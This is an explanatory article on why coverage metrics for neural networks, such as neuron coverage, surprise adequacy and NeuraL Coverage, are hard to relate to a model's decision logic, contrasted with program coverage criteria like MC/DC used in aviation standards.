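# Why coverage numbers for neural networks are hard to relate to the rules a model uses

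## What a coverage number tells you about a program, and why a trained network is different

Test coverage measures how much of a piece of software a set of tests has exercised, usually as a percentage. Tests with 80% statement coverage, for example, have run four fifths of a program's statements at least once. The parts of a program that a tester counts are also its decision logic, the rules by which it turns inputs into outputs, so it is clear what the percentage is a share of. Since 2017 researchers have applied the idea to neural networks, which acquire their behaviour from example data and contain no written rules. A network's coverage number has the same form as a program's, but it is much harder to say what it is a share of.

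### Counting the parts of a program

A test suite is the set of inputs used to test a program, and a coverage criterion specifies what the suite must exercise. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt, who wrote a standard textbook on testing. They define a criterion as one or more rules that "impose specific test requirements" on a suite, and it must describe those requirements completely and unambiguously. The coverage number is usually the share of the requirements that the suite has met.

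Most coverage criteria for programs are based on the control-flow graph, a diagram in which each node is a step of the program and each arrow leads to a step that can come next. Statement coverage counts the steps, branch coverage (also called decision coverage) counts the arrows leaving each point where more than one step can come next, and path coverage counts whole routes from entry to exit. All three are forms of structural coverage because they count internal parts of the program.

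A program that returns the larger of two numbers is enough to show how this works:

```
if x > y:
    return x
else:
    return y
```

*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the graph of such a program to explain what coverage measures. The graph has two branches, one for each rule: if x is larger, return x; otherwise, return y. If the test suite contains only (3, 1), the program takes the first branch and returns 3, so branch coverage is 50%. Adding a thousand more pairs with the larger number first, such as (5, 2), leaves coverage at 50%. A tester can look up the missing branch, see which rule is untested, and write a test for it, such as (1, 3).

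Full coverage does not make the program correct. If the programmer had typed `x > 0` instead of `x > y`, the tests (3, 1) and (-1, 3) would cover both branches and the program would return the right answer for each, but for (1, 3) it would return 1 instead of 3. Coverage shows that the tests reached a rule, but whether they can reveal an error in it depends on which inputs reached it and what the tester compared the outputs with.

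### Stronger criteria

Statement coverage is the weakest of the common criteria. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives an example with two decisions in a row. The program divides z by x if x is greater than 1 and y is 0, then adds 1 to z if z is 2 or y is greater than 1. The input x = 2, y = 0, z = 4 runs every statement. It would still do so, with the same result, if the programmer had mistakenly written "or" instead of "and" in the first decision. This input covers only 50% of the branches, because neither decision comes out false, and one of the four paths. Path coverage is stricter, but each further independent decision doubles the number of paths, so twenty decisions give more than a million.

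Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, looks inside the decisions instead. A condition is a simple true-or-false expression such as "y is 0", and a decision may join several of them with "and" and "or". MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition, on its own, can change the outcome of its decision. Hayhurst and colleagues compare it with weaker criteria on the decision "A or B", where TF stands for a test in which A is true and B is false:

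| Criterion | Tests that satisfy it | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision coverage | TF, FF | B has no effect |
| Condition coverage | TF, FT | The decision never comes out false |
| Condition/decision coverage | TT, FF | The code has "A and B", or A alone, or B alone |
| MC/DC | TF, FT, FF | None of these errors |

With MC/DC, going from FF to TF changes only A and flips the outcome, and going from FF to FT does the same for B. MC/DC generally takes at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n inputs, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report two expressions with 36 or more conditions in the logic of five airborne systems from 1995. For 36 inputs, MC/DC might need 37 tests, while trying every combination at a hundred tests a second would take almost 22 years.

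### What safety standards use coverage for

In aviation, which of these criteria apply depends on the harm a failure could do. Developers of airborne software normally seek approval under DO-178C, the current version of DO-178, which sorts software into levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, levels E and D have no structural coverage requirements, level C requires full statement coverage, level B adds full decision coverage, and level A adds full MC/DC. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar grading in the automotive standard ISO 26262, with statement coverage for the lowest integrity level and MC/DC for the highest.

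In these standards, the percentage matters less than why some code went untested. Under DO-178, developers write tests from the requirements, the list of things the software is supposed to do, and then measure which code those tests ran. They must explain any code that no test reached. The tests may be incomplete, a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something nobody asked for. This last problem is hard to find from the requirements alone, because programmers make choices about the code's structure that the requirements don't specify. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a stop-light monitor. One programmer sets "red is on" when the red light is lit, and another sets it when neither green nor yellow is lit. The two versions agree as long as one light is always on, but in a power cut only the second reports red.

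Structural coverage cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented, because there is no code to leave uncovered. It reveals other problems only if an engineer can understand the unexecuted lines.

### A weak forecast of faults found

Even for ordinary programs, a high coverage number is a poor guide to how many faults a test suite will catch, so it would be a mistake to expect more of coverage for networks. The best-known evidence comes from *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014). The study drew 31,000 random suites from the tests of five large Java programs, planted small artificial faults in the code, and measured what share of the faults each suite caught. Suites with higher coverage caught more faults, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95, but they also contained more tests. Among suites of equal size, the correlation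 was always lower, typically low to moderate. It fell to about zero for Joda Time and stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI. Stricter coverage criteria predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage did.

Six years later, Holmes co-authored a paper objecting to this kind of comparison. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) point out that developers do not aim to write a fixed number of tests. They add that size and coverage rise together, so holding one constant necessarily weakens the apparent effect of the other. They instead compared ways of choosing tests, using 231 real faults. Tests picked to raise coverage found more faults on average than the same number picked at random. But when they cut fault-detecting suites down to subsets that kept full coverage, the suites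 lost much of their ability to detect the faults.

Newer results are broadly similar. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found correlations below 0.5 between coverage and the detection of real bugs in suites written by large language models, even without controlling for suite size. The correlation was moderate to strong only when comparing averages between models. According to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), Chekam and colleagues found that fault detection rises significantly only once coverage is high.

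The coverage percentage is therefore a weak predictor of how well a test suite finds faults. The list of uncovered parts is more useful, and Inozemtseva and Holmes themselves recommend coverage for finding the under-tested parts of a program. They doubt that aviation's expensive MC/DC requirement improves quality. However, Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, cite a case study by Dupuy and Leveson in which the extra tests written to reach MC/DC exposed important errors. The two findings are compatible because a random suite can reach high coverage without targeting anything in particular, while an engineer who examines a gap can write a test specifically for it. It is unclear whether engineers can use coverage gaps this way for a trained network.

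### One input runs all of a network's code

A neural network consists of simple computing units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The output is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. In a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes such as "dog" and "cat", the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction.

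Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training adjusts them step by step until the network's outputs match a large set of labelled examples, and there are a great many to adjust: more than 60,000 adjustable values in LeNet, an early network for reading digits, and more than 100 million in the image classifier VGG-16, by the count of Gerasimou and colleagues. The code that runs the finished network is short by comparison. Simplified, it comes to this:

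```
for each layer:
    for each neuron in the layer:
        s = weighted sum of the incoming numbers
        activation = max(0, s)
return the class with the highest score
```

Any input, whether a photograph of a dog or random noise, runs every one of these lines, so statement coverage is 100% after the first test. Branch coverage is usually complete after one test too. If the programmer writes the ReLU step as an if-else, all the neurons share that one decision, and in a network of realistic size a single input will normally make some sums positive and others negative, which covers both branches. The result would be the same for a well-trained network, a badly trained one or one filled with random numbers, because they run the same code and differ only in their weights, which code coverage does not measure.

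Aviation engineers have run into this problem. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note that one test case can give a neural network 100% structural coverage. They also report that the European regulator EASA will at first accept no machine learning in components at levels A or B, because operating experience and accepted methods of assurance are lacking. At lower levels, a system can be designed to avoid the coverage requirement. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues describe a level C system they built that reads airport signs with two dissimilar networks and suppresses the output when they disagree. Each network therefore has to meet only level D, where DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage.

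People often explain the difficulty by calling a network a black box, but the phrase has two meanings. In software testing, it describes a method. A black-box tester uses only inputs and outputs, while a white-box tester also looks at the internals. Kim and colleagues use the term this way for a criterion that measures variety among the inputs without consulting the neurons. In machine learning, the phrase describes the model itself. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to decision-making that is implicit in a model's parameters, and Xie and colleagues call networks black boxes because people usually cannot interpret them. A company that can inspect every weight of its own network has full white-box access, but the network is still a black box in the second sense, and more access would not help the company interpret a coverage number.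 From here on, "black box" means a model whose weights are open to inspection but whose decision logic nobody can read from them.

### Three conditions for reading the number

The program that returns the larger of two numbers shows what a network would need in place of branches. We can read a coverage number as coverage of decision logic if we know what each counted unit means, we know how many units there are, and each unit is tied to the decision.

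Testers can act on a coverage gap when they know what the uncovered part means. They can describe the `else` branch in terms of x and y, then use that description to choose the next test. When nobody can describe what an uncovered unit in a network means, testers can only try more inputs and see whether the coverage number goes up.

Coverage can be expressed as a percentage only if the total is known. Kim and colleagues argue that a coverage score for a neural network therefore needs a known upper limit, which also gives testers a point at which to stop. They add that coverage should never fall when a tester adds tests, since new tests cannot undo what earlier ones exercised. In their analysis, one prominent criterion for networks, based on how widely activations vary, fails both requirements.

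Statement coverage counts every line that runs, even one that has no effect on the program's answer, such as a line that writes the time to a log file. MC/DC is stricter about the conditions inside a decision, because the tester has to show that changing a condition changes the decision's outcome.

The lines of a network's code meet only the requirement of a known total. They describe plain arithmetic and contain no rule about dogs or cats. All of them run for every decision, so line coverage cannot distinguish one decision from another. Neurons are the natural thing to count instead. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation passes a chosen threshold on at least one test. The total number of neurons is also known exactly, but it is far less clear that a neuron has a meaning anyone can state, or that its passing a threshold has much to do with the network's answer.

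## The case for counting neuron activity

Researchers who count neurons assume that training makes different neurons respond to different features. In an image classifier, neurons in the early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and neurons in later layers to things like noses, wheels and headlights. If so, a neuron that no test has activated represents something the network learned but nobody has tested, much like an unexecuted line in a program. A more modest view is that the count only has to help a search program find inputs the network gets wrong, even if it doesn't measure decision logic.

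### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage, the first criterion of this kind, came from Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*. For a test suite T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t, the formula is

$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

where out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x. The unit counted is the single neuron, which they compare to a program statement, since both take results from earlier steps and pass a new result on. A neuron that outputs zero has no influence on the next layer, so for that input it resembles a line that did not run. Pei and colleagues also cite earlier work on visualising networks for the claim that "each neuron tends to learn a different set of rules than others". They concede in a footnote that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular object or property.

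Their example is a small network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. A picture of a red car activates five of its eight neurons, so coverage is 62.5%. They point out that few pictures would strongly activate both the "nose" neuron and the "red" neuron, so ordinary testing could easily miss a network that mistakes a clown for a car. That is a good reason to test unusual inputs, but neuron coverage would not reveal this gap because it counts neurons one at a time. A red car and an ordinary face would cover both neurons, even though neither picture activates both.

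The number also depends heavily on the threshold. Where layers differ in their range of activations, Pei and colleagues rescale them before applying the threshold: for each input, the lowest activation in a layer becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose a layer has five neurons and the test suite has two images:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
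| Image A, activation | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Image A, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Image B, activation | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Image B, rescaled | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 0, image A activates neurons 2, 3 and 4, and image B activates neurons 1, 3 and 5. Together they activate all five neurons, so coverage is 100%. With a threshold of 0.75, image A activates only neuron 2 and image B activates only neuron 3, so coverage falls to 40%.

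Neuron coverage also falls in real networks as the threshold rises. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports results for LeNet-1, a small network, on MNIST, the standard test set of handwritten digits. Coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0, 62% at 0.2, 31% at 0.5 and 24% at 0.75. For ResNet20, a larger network that classifies colour images, coverage stayed above 99% up to a threshold of 0.5, then dropped to 14% at 0.75.

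### What DeepXplore found

DeepXplore is also the name of a tool that generates tests. It needs several networks trained for the same task and a starting input, or seed, that they all classify alike. The tool picks one of the networks and a neuron that no test has activated so far. It then changes the input in small steps to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

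Here F(x)[c] is a network's score for the original class c, j is the chosen network, and f_n is the activation of the chosen neuron. The first two terms lower the chosen network's score for the original class while keeping the other networks' scores for it high. The last term rewards new coverage, and λ₂ sets its weight. When the networks disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the new input by hand.

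Pei and colleagues tried this on 15 networks that read digits, classified photographs, steered cars or detected malware. Starting from 2,000 seed inputs, they found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network. One driving network correctly turned left at a bend, but on a slightly darker version of the same image it turned right, into the guardrail.

These results show that the tool finds errors, but the evidence for neuron coverage itself is weaker. At a threshold of 0.75, ten random inputs activated between 0.3% and 33% of a network's neurons. Unlike code coverage, neuron coverage can therefore distinguish between small test suites, but so could almost any quantity that varies between inputs.

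A more telling experiment used LeNet-5, which has 268 neurons and activated about 84 of them per digit. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 46. Pei and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage estimates how many different rules the tests have triggered. The difference in overlap shows that activity depends on the class of the image, but not that each neuron encodes its own rule, because the same pattern would appear if the network represented each digit by a combination of neurons.

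Pei and colleagues also generated digit images with and without the coverage term, in three runs. With the term, neuron coverage rose by just over one percentage point and the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%. The images generated with the term were 7% to 30% further from their seeds, which Pei and colleagues count as greater diversity. But they calculated this distance by adding up the pixel changes, so it measures how much each image changed, not whether the images exposed different faults.

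### Dividing up each neuron's range

The next proposal still measured the activity of individual neurons but dropped the common threshold. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) observed that some neurons have high activations that barely vary and others have low activations that vary a lot, so one threshold cannot suit them all. They also objected to rescaling activations separately for each image, which in the table above makes an activation of 4 pass the 0.75 threshold for image A and fail it for image B.

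One approach runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest activation. Since training data shapes what the network does, this approach treats the range between them as the neuron's main function and everything outside it as corner cases. Errors can occur in both, so it defines coverage criteria for both.

For k-multisection neuron coverage, the tester divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections. The unit counted is the section:

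$$\text{KMNC} = \frac{\text{number of sections reached, added up over all neurons}}{k \times |N|}$$

Two further criteria count the places where tests go beyond the training range. If U is the number of neurons that some test pushes above their training maximum, and L the number that some test pushes below their minimum, then

$$\text{neuron boundary coverage} = \frac{U + L}{2|N|} \qquad \text{strong neuron activation coverage} = \frac{U}{|N|}$$

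The reason for a separate criterion for the upper end is that, in some interpretability research, unusually active neurons seemed to carry useful patterns.

Suppose a neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5. Four tests that produce activations of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12 reach two of the neuron's five sections, or 40%. The 12 lies outside the range, so it adds nothing to that figure but counts towards the other two criteria.

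Top-k neuron coverage instead compares each neuron with the others in its layer. It is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active on at least one test. Ma and colleagues reason that neurons in one layer often play similar roles, and that the most active ones indicate what the network is mainly doing. A related measure, top-k neuron patterns, counts the different combinations of top-k neurons across all layers and is not given as a percentage.

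To test the criteria, Ma and colleagues used three LeNet networks and two large classifiers of photographs, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. They measured coverage for ordinary test images, then added an equal number of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and on purpose so that the model gets them wrong. For LeNet-4, adding the examples from one attack algorithm, JSMA, had this effect:

| Criterion | Ordinary tests | With adversarial examples |
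|---|---|---|
| k-multisection (k = 10,000) | 39.7% | 52.3% |
| Neuron boundary | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| Strong neuron activation | 13.5% | 27.7% |
| Top-1 neuron | 62.2% | 66.2% |

DeepXplore's neuron coverage hardly changed in the same comparison, which Ma and colleagues present as an advantage of the new criteria. But the enlarged suite had twice as many tests, and without a control suite enlarged by ordinary images, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from size. The type of attack also mattered, since adding examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes subtler changes, left LeNet-4's strong neuron activation coverage unchanged at 13.5%. Ma and colleagues caution that higher coverage does not necessarily mean that tests will detect new defects.

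### Pairs of neurons, after MC/DC

None of these criteria measures how one neuron affects another. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) added this by adapting MC/DC, which requires testers to show that each condition can change its decision. They treat a neuron in one layer as the decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. They reason that later layers build complex features out of simpler ones, so a tester should check whether the simple features are present and how they affect the complex ones.

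The unit counted in sign-sign coverage is a pair of neurons in adjacent layers, i in layer k and j in layer k + 1. A neuron's sign is positive if its weighted sum is zero or more, and negative otherwise. Two tests cover the pair if

- neuron i changes sign between the tests,
- every other neuron in layer k keeps its sign, and
- neuron j changes sign.

Coverage is then

$$\text{SSC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (i, j) \text{ covered by some two tests}}{\text{number of pairs } (i, j)}$$

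The definition also allows groups of neurons in place of single ones, on the assumption that a group represents a feature. Three variants replace one or both sign changes with a change in value, and the tester decides how large it must be. Sun and colleagues prove that full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage. They also note that a few training images can achieve full neuron coverage.

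They generated tests for ten digit-reading networks by looking for the smallest change to an image that would cover the next pair. Sign-sign coverage reached between 87% and 100%, and between 6% and 19% of the test pairs were adversarial examples. Ordinary test sets score much lower. Usman and colleagues measured 6% for LeNet-1 and 44% for LeNet-4.

Sign-sign coverage is the closest of these criteria to a test of cause and effect, but it is not quite one. Sun and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network in which a later neuron computes 2a − 7b + c from three earlier neurons. Between their two tests, a falls from 0.4 to 0 and changes sign, b rises from 0 to 2 and keeps its sign, and c stays at 0 after ReLU. The later neuron's sum goes from 0.8 to −14, so the pair of a and the later neuron counts as covered. But the whole −14 comes from b. If only a had changed, the sum would have been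 0 and its sign would have stayed positive. Holding the other conditions fixed in a program isolates the effect of one condition because each is either true or false, but holding the signs of other neurons fixed does not, because their values can still change a great deal.

### Distance from the training data

Another criticism of counting neurons is that it reveals little about any single test. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, point out that every input whose activations all stay within the training range gets the same k-multisection score, 1/k. Counting also doesn't distinguish an input that barely leaves the range from one that goes far beyond it. They propose measuring how unfamiliar each input is, because they expect networks to make more errors on unfamiliar inputs.

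They record the activations of all the neurons for an input as a list of numbers, its activation trace, and compare it with the traces of the training data. One version of their measure estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the new one, and takes the negative logarithm of that density. The other version, for classifiers, uses distances:

$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to } x_a}{\text{distance from } x_a \text{ to } x_b}$$

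If the network classifies a new image x as a cat, x_a is the closest training example to x that it also classifies as a cat, and x_b is the closest training example to x_a that it puts in another class. All distances are between activation traces. If x is 3 units from x_a, and x_a is 4 units from x_b, the surprise is 3/4, or 0.75.

Surprise coverage divides the scale from 0 to a chosen upper limit U into n equal buckets:

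$$\text{SC}(T) = \frac{\text{number of buckets that contain at least one test}}{n}$$

With U = 2 and four buckets, the cat image falls into the second bucket and gives 25% coverage on its own. The measure counts degrees of unfamiliarity rather than parts of the network, and Kim, Feldt and Yoo say that this differs from structural coverage. Surprise has no natural maximum, so the tester has to choose the upper limit, U. This limit also keeps out irrelevant inputs, such as a traffic sign given to an animal classifier. Each input can fill only one bucket, whereas a single software test can run many lines of code.

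In their experiments, a simple classifier used surprise scores to separate adversarial examples from ordinary images. It ranked an adversarial example above an ordinary image up to 100% of the time for MNIST and 94.5% for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. When a network was retrained on adversarial examples, choosing ones with a wider range of surprise improved its accuracy against such examples by up to 77.5%. Both results suggest that activation traces contain useful information about unfamiliar inputs, even if nobody knows what an individual neuron represents.

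### Whole layers

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, went further and rejected the comparison between neurons and statements. In their view neurons in a layer work jointly, so the layer is the smallest meaningful unit, and a good test suite makes its activations vary in many ways. They set out eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

| Requirement | Reason |
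|---|---|
| Treat activations as continuous numbers | Sorting them into "on" and "off" loses information |
| Measure how neurons vary together | Neurons in a layer process features jointly |
| Describe how a layer's outputs are distributed | Different inputs produce different distributions |
| Respond to how dense the outputs are | Errors are likelier where outputs are rare |
| Be able to use training data | Training determines how the network works |
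| Run as matrix operations | This can make the calculation over 100 times faster |
| Update cheaply after each new input | Test generators produce inputs a few at a time |
| Need no settings from the user | Results depend heavily on them, with little guidance on how to choose |

None of these eight requirements involves a link to decision logic. A criterion could meet them all even if nobody could say which rule it measures or whether the measured activity affects the network's answer. Yuan and colleagues also scored twelve earlier criteria against the list, including NPC, which Xie and colleagues designed specifically to follow a network's decision logic. Yuan and colleagues give NPC no credit for this and count it as a drawback that NPC needs the network's weights and gradients as well as its activations.

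Their own criterion, NeuraL Coverage or NLC, is based on covariance, which is positive when two neurons tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely its activation spreads. For each layer l with m_l neurons, NLC averages the absolute covariances of all pairs, and then adds up the layers:

$$\text{NLC} = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\text{cov}(n_i, n_j)|$$

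If a layer has two neurons with variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 1.5, it contributes (4 + 1 + 1.5 + 1.5) / 4 = 2. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues object that the result is not a percentage and has no maximum. Adding new inputs can also lower the variance, so Yuan and colleagues update the value only when it rises.

They first checked whether NLC is higher for more varied test suites. For image classifiers, they compared the full test set with two artificial suites, one the same size and one ten times as large, both made by adding random noise to only 100 of the test images. NLC ranked the real test set highest in every case. On ResNet50 with CIFAR-10, it rose above its training-data value by 1.03 for the test set, 0.47 for the larger artificial suite and 0.05 for the smaller one. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose by 2.15 percentage points for the test set, 4.54 for the larger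 artificial suite and 2.52 for the smaller one, so it ranked the larger artificial suite first. Most of the older criteria also depended more on the number of tests than on their variety.

Yuan and colleagues added adversarial noise to 1,000 test images but kept only noise that left the network's answers unchanged. With noise from the Carlini-Wagner attack, two of DeepGauge's criteria, neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage, still rose more than they did for the full test set, which was ten times larger. These criteria therefore seem to respond to the noise itself, whether or not it causes an error. NLC rose less for these harmless images than for the full test set, and it rose more for real adversarial examples.

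Even so, Yuan and colleagues claim little about how well the number describes what a network does. They admit that coverage criteria for networks, including theirs, share a "shallow interpretability". At a threshold of 0.2, the CIFAR-10 training images alone bring ResNet's neuron coverage to 100%, and the researchers warn that such a score does not mean the tests have revealed all of the network's behaviour.

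### Coverage as a guide for finding tests

A more modest case for coverage is that it can guide a search for errors. A test generator can alter an input at random, keep the altered version if coverage rises, and repeat. It matters more that this search finds more errors than that the coverage number means anything. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses coverage more directly. Its tool takes a requirement that no test has met, such as activating a particular neuron, finds the existing test that comes closest to meeting it, and calculates a new input that does. A separate check then looks for adversarial examples among the results. Sun, Wu and colleagues also call coverage a proxy for confidence in a network's safety, but their method uses it only to supply targets.

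Yuan and colleagues compared criteria in this role by altering images for up to six hours or 10,000 rounds. These are the results for ResNet:

| Guide | CIFAR-10: errors / images kept | ImageNet: errors / images kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
| k-multisection | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Top-k patterns | 5,983 / 9,380 | 7,190 / 10,000 |
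| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

NLC did best by a wide margin, and its images scored better on standard measures of how natural they looked. But guiding the search by coverage does not help in general. Searches guided by neuron coverage found far fewer errors than random changes did, although a larger share of the images they kept were errors. The comparison with random changes is uneven, since the random search did not check that altered images stayed close enough to the originals.

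Most later research has followed this practical route. The survey by Guo and colleagues covers 89 papers published between October 2017 and April 2025. Besides defining criteria, these papers use coverage to generate tests and to choose which inputs are worth labelling. According to Guo and colleagues, test generation assumes that exploring more of a model's behaviour makes finding errors more likely.

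The early criteria are still in use, too. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) provides a common framework for measuring the quality of test data. It includes neuron coverage, top-k, k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage, and both versions of surprise, along with methods that do not count neurons, but it leaves out sign-sign coverage and NLC. Researchers have also applied the criteria to language models, as in *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026). It is harder to establish how much the criteria are used outside research. Kao and colleagues cite interviews in which industrial developers said that existing tools were hard to adopt and fitted poorly with their other software, and some published criteria have no public code.

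## The case that activation counts do not show which rules were tested

Xie and colleagues object that nobody knows whether each newly activated neuron stands for a newly tested rule. A tester who takes "90% neuron coverage" as a measure of how much decision logic was tested assumes that it does. This assumption is hard to check on an image classifier, because nobody can list the classifier's rules, but easy to check on a network small enough for someone to write down its rules.

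### A network with two known rules

The following network is an invented illustration and does not come from the literature. It has three ReLU neurons and returns the larger of two numbers, like the short program that introduced branch coverage:

$$\max(x, y) = \text{relu}(x - y) + \text{relu}(y) - \text{relu}(-y)$$

The last two terms always add up to y, whether y is positive or negative. The first term adds the amount by which x exceeds y, or nothing if it doesn't. The network therefore follows the program's two rules: return x if x is larger, and otherwise return y. Three tests are enough to compare the rules with the neurons:

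| Test | relu(x − y) | relu(y) | relu(−y) | Output | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | return x |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | return y |
| (−1, −2) | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | return x |

With a threshold of 0, the test (3, 1) activates two of the three neurons, so coverage is 67%. Adding (1, 3) exercises the other rule but activates no new neuron, so coverage stays at 67%. If we add (−1, −2) instead, coverage rises to 100%, even though this test exercises no new rule.

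The higher score can also go with the worse test suite. Suppose training had produced slightly different constants, so that the network computes

$$\text{relu}(x - y + 10) + \text{relu}(y) - \text{relu}(-y) - 10$$

This equals the larger of x and y − 10, which is wrong whenever y is larger. The tests (3, 1) and (−1, −2) still activate all three neurons, and the network answers both correctly. For (1, 3) it returns 1 instead of 3, so the suite with 67% coverage finds an error that the suite with 100% coverage misses.

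Neuron coverage can reveal real gaps in the tests. If the third neuron's outgoing weight were −0.5 instead of −1, only (−1, −2) would reveal the mistake, because the network would return 0 instead of −1. A tester using neuron coverage could notice that no test had activated this neuron. The measure shows whether the tests have used each part of the network, but two of the three parts here deal with the sign of y, which appears in neither rule.

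One problem is that relu(x − y) is zero when the network uses the "return y" rule, and neuron coverage counts only active neurons. A criterion could instead count the active and inactive states of each neuron separately, for a total of six states in this network. The tests (3, 1) and (1, 3) would then cover four states, while (3, 1) and (−1, −2) would cover five, so the suite that exercises only one rule would still score higher. Full coverage would at least require a test of each rule, since relu(x − y) would have to be active in one test and inactive in another. But a tester who saw that the inactive state was missing could write the right test only if they knew what that state meant.

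### The same function with a different score

A coverage number also depends on details of the network that make no difference to its behaviour. Multiplying the input to a ReLU neuron by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so one can make a neuron's activation four times as large and divide its outgoing weight by four without changing what the network computes. Doing this to the second neuron gives

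$$\max(x, y) = \text{relu}(x - y) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{relu}(4y) - \text{relu}(-y)$$

DeepXplore's version of neuron coverage rescales the activations in a layer to between 0 and 1 for each input. With a threshold of 0.75, the tests (3, 1) and (1, 3) give these results:

| | (3, 1), rescaled | (1, 3), rescaled | Neurons activated | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | first and second | 67% |
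| Rewritten network | 0.5, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | second only | 33% |

Coverage has halved, even though the tests are the same and both networks return the same output for every possible input. NeuraL Coverage (NLC), the criterion based on how activations vary together, instead rises from 0.44 to 2.78 for the same two tests, because a neuron with activations four times as large has sixteen times the variance.

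Some criteria give the same score after this change. K-multisection coverage divides up each neuron's training range, which grows by the same factor as its activations, so the score stays the same. DeepCon, which Guo and colleagues describe in their survey, multiplies each neuron's output by its weight to the next layer and counts how many of these products pass a threshold. The factor of four cancels out in each product, so DeepCon's score would not change either.

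A different rewriting avoids this. Swapping the roles of x and y gives relu(y − x) + relu(x) − relu(−x), which also computes the larger number. With plain neuron coverage and a threshold of 0, the tests (3, 1) and (−1, −2) activate two neurons instead of three, so their coverage falls from 100% to 67%. DeepCon's score also changes, because on the test (3, 1) two neurons make a positive contribution in the original network and only one does in the swapped version.

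This problem arises even though engineers have no reason to rewrite a trained network in this way just to change its score. Training produces one of countless equivalent versions of the same function, and it does not select the version whose neurons would be most useful to count. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore get different scores from the same tests, and a target such as 90% can be much harder to reach on one than on the other.

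### Program coverage also depends on how the code is written

A defender of neuron coverage can reply that the same is true of programs, even for MC/DC, the criterion that aviation requires for its most critical software. Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage*, showed this by comparing programs that store intermediate results in extra variables with equivalent programs that do not. With the variables renamed, their small example is:

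```
either = a or b
result = either and c
```

A programmer could also write it on one line:

```
result = (a or b) and c
```

The four tests TFF, FTF, FFT and TTT (the values of a, b and c in order) achieve full MC/DC on the two-line version, because a and b each change the value of `either`, but only 33% on the one-line version. In the two tests where a and b differ, c is false, so the result is false whatever a and b are. Rajan and colleagues call this masking.

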